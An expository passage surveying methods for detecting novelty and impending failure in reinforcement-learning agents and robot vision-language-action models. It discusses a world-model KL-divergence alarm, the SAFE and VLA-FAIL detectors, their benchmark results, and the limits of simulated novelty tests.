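In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions work. It could detect a change by watching for falling rewards, but Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, warn that by the time rewards fall, it may be too late to recover. They also object to detectors that need tuning, such as RIQN, an earlier method that feeds the prediction errors of several models into the CUSUM algorithm. CUSUM's threshold and drift have to suit the environment, and setting them requires some idea of how large the effects of a novelty will be.

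Their own detector, published at a conference in 2025, takes its limit from the world model itself. The model combines its memory of past steps with the current image to form a belief about the state of the world. The detector then removes some of this information and measures how far the belief moves. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of difference between probability distributions that is never negative. Let $A$ be the divergence when the model has only its memory, $B$ when it has neither memory nor image, and $C$ when it has only the image. The detector raises an alarm unless

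$$A\le B-C .$$

$A$ is the surprise, which measures how much the image adds to what the model predicted. The limit on surprise is $B-C$, which measures how much the image helps a model with no memory. An alarm goes off when $A$ exceeds this limit. Suppose $A$ is 1, $B$ is 10 and $C$ is 2. The limit is 8, so there is no alarm. Then lava appears in a maze that never had any. The surprise rises to 7, and $C$ rises to 5 because the model also has trouble interpreting the image alone. The limit drops to 5, so the alarm goes off. If the image misleads the model so badly that $C$ exceeds $B$, the limit is negative and an alarm is certain.

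Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in simple mazes, Atari games and simulated bodies, then moved them to altered versions, such as a road-crossing game with invisible cars. They recorded 300 episodes in each altered environment without retraining the agents. *Do World Models Already Have Built-In Anomaly Detection?*, a presentation of the same work, reports that the world model detected novel transitions more effectively than previous methods.

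The detector responds to a surprising image whether or not the agent is about to fail, so it detects novelty rather than failure. Because it has no threshold, users can't adjust the trade-off between delay and false alarms, even if they can tolerate only a few false alarms. It also checks each observation separately. Zollicoffer and colleagues define a novelty as a permanent change, but a brief sensor fault could also violate the inequality.

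### Robots that are about to fail

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the pot on the stove". *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that warns when such a robot is about to fail. VLAs succeed at up to 80% to 90% of the tasks they trained on and about 30% to 60% of new ones. A detector that treated every new task as a failure would therefore be wrong about 30% to 60% of the time, so the *SAFE* detector predicts failure directly.

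The detector is a small network that takes the internal features of the vision-language-action (VLA) model as input at each step. It is trained on complete runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. One version adds up the scores from each step, much like CUSUM but without subtracting an allowance each time. The total can therefore rise during a successful run too, so the threshold has to change as the run goes on.

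*SAFE* sets that threshold by conformal prediction, which turns past scores into a limit with a known error rate. The developers collect successful runs and draw a curve that about 95% of them stay below from start to finish. If new successful runs resemble the old ones, at most about 5% will cause a false alarm. But *SAFE* draws the curve from familiar tasks and then uses it on unfamiliar ones, where successful runs may look different. The curve also does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

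The next table gives average AUROCs in simulation. AUROC here is the chance that a failed run reaches a higher peak score than a successful one. The last two methods don't work with every VLA, so their averages cover fewer tests.

| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, adding up scores | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| *SAFE*, network with memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 0.81 | 0.74 |
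| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Consistency of successive actions | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Highest uncertainty in the output | 0.56 | 0.62 |

*SAFE* has almost no advantage over the distance scores on familiar tasks and a modest one on new tasks. The Mahalanobis score drops the most on new tasks, from 0.88 to 0.53 in one set of simulations. Even these distance scores compared each run with examples of both success and failure, an advantage that a pure novelty detector wouldn't have.

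The developers also tested 13 tasks on a real robot arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, and kept three tasks out of training. *SAFE* again did best, by a small margin. The developers measured delay as the fraction of a failed run that passes before the alarm, counting a missed failure as the whole run. In simulation, *SAFE* could detect many failures early, possibly before the point where people judged that the robot had failed. On the real robot, some alarms came only after the arm had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper.

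*VLA-FAIL* (2026) comes closer to novelty detection. It needs no examples of failure and combines two warning signs. The first is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the VLA's features are from those of its training data. The second is a mismatch between successive plans. A VLA plans several actions ahead and replans before finishing them, so two plans can cover the same moment. If they differ there, the robot is probably behaving erratically. The distance can detect a new situation even if the robot would handle it well, while a mismatch can reveal a failure in a familiar situation.

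*VLA-FAIL* is meant for vision-language-action models (VLAs) given extra training on particular tasks. An unfamiliar feature is probably a better sign of trouble in these models than in a general-purpose robot, which meets new tasks all the time. The paper also proposes a measure that scores how accurate and how early detections are, without fixing a threshold.

### Designed novelties and real ones

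When testers simulate a novelty, they know exactly when the change happened, which they need to know to measure how long an agent takes to detect it and to tell false alarms from correct ones. They can also repeat the same change many times and hide it from the developers, so a good score is evidence that an agent can handle some changes nobody prepared it for.

The changes in SAIL-ON's trials are sudden and permanent, but many real faults are intermittent or gradual. A loose cable, for example, might cause an error of 4 at every tenth step, with errors of 1 in between. In the earlier cusum example, the total would jump to 2.5 and fall back to zero within five steps, so a threshold of 5 would never catch the fault. If a brake wears out over months, an agent that keeps updating its world model may learn each small change as normal.

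Designers also choose novelties that an agent can handle. Every altered task in NovPhy has a solution, while a real robot may face a task that has none and need to recognize this and stop. Simulators can also reveal clues, such as the object names that Feeney and colleagues had to hide. Kejriwal and Thomas relied partly on the teams' good faith not to exploit such clues. Simulators leave out much real-world noise too, such as the noise that confused the underwater vehicle at sea.

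In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue that a fully developed open-world learner should be "antifragile", meaning that it gets better at handling adverse events as it experiences them. NovPhy can't measure this because it resets the agent before every trial. Anything an agent learned from 39 changes would be erased before it faced the fortieth.

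The real-robot runs in *SAFE* avoid some of these limits, since nobody designed the failures. They are also easy to label, because anyone watching can see whether the robot completed its task. Labelling them as novel or familiar would be much harder, because it would require knowing what was in the VLA's training data.
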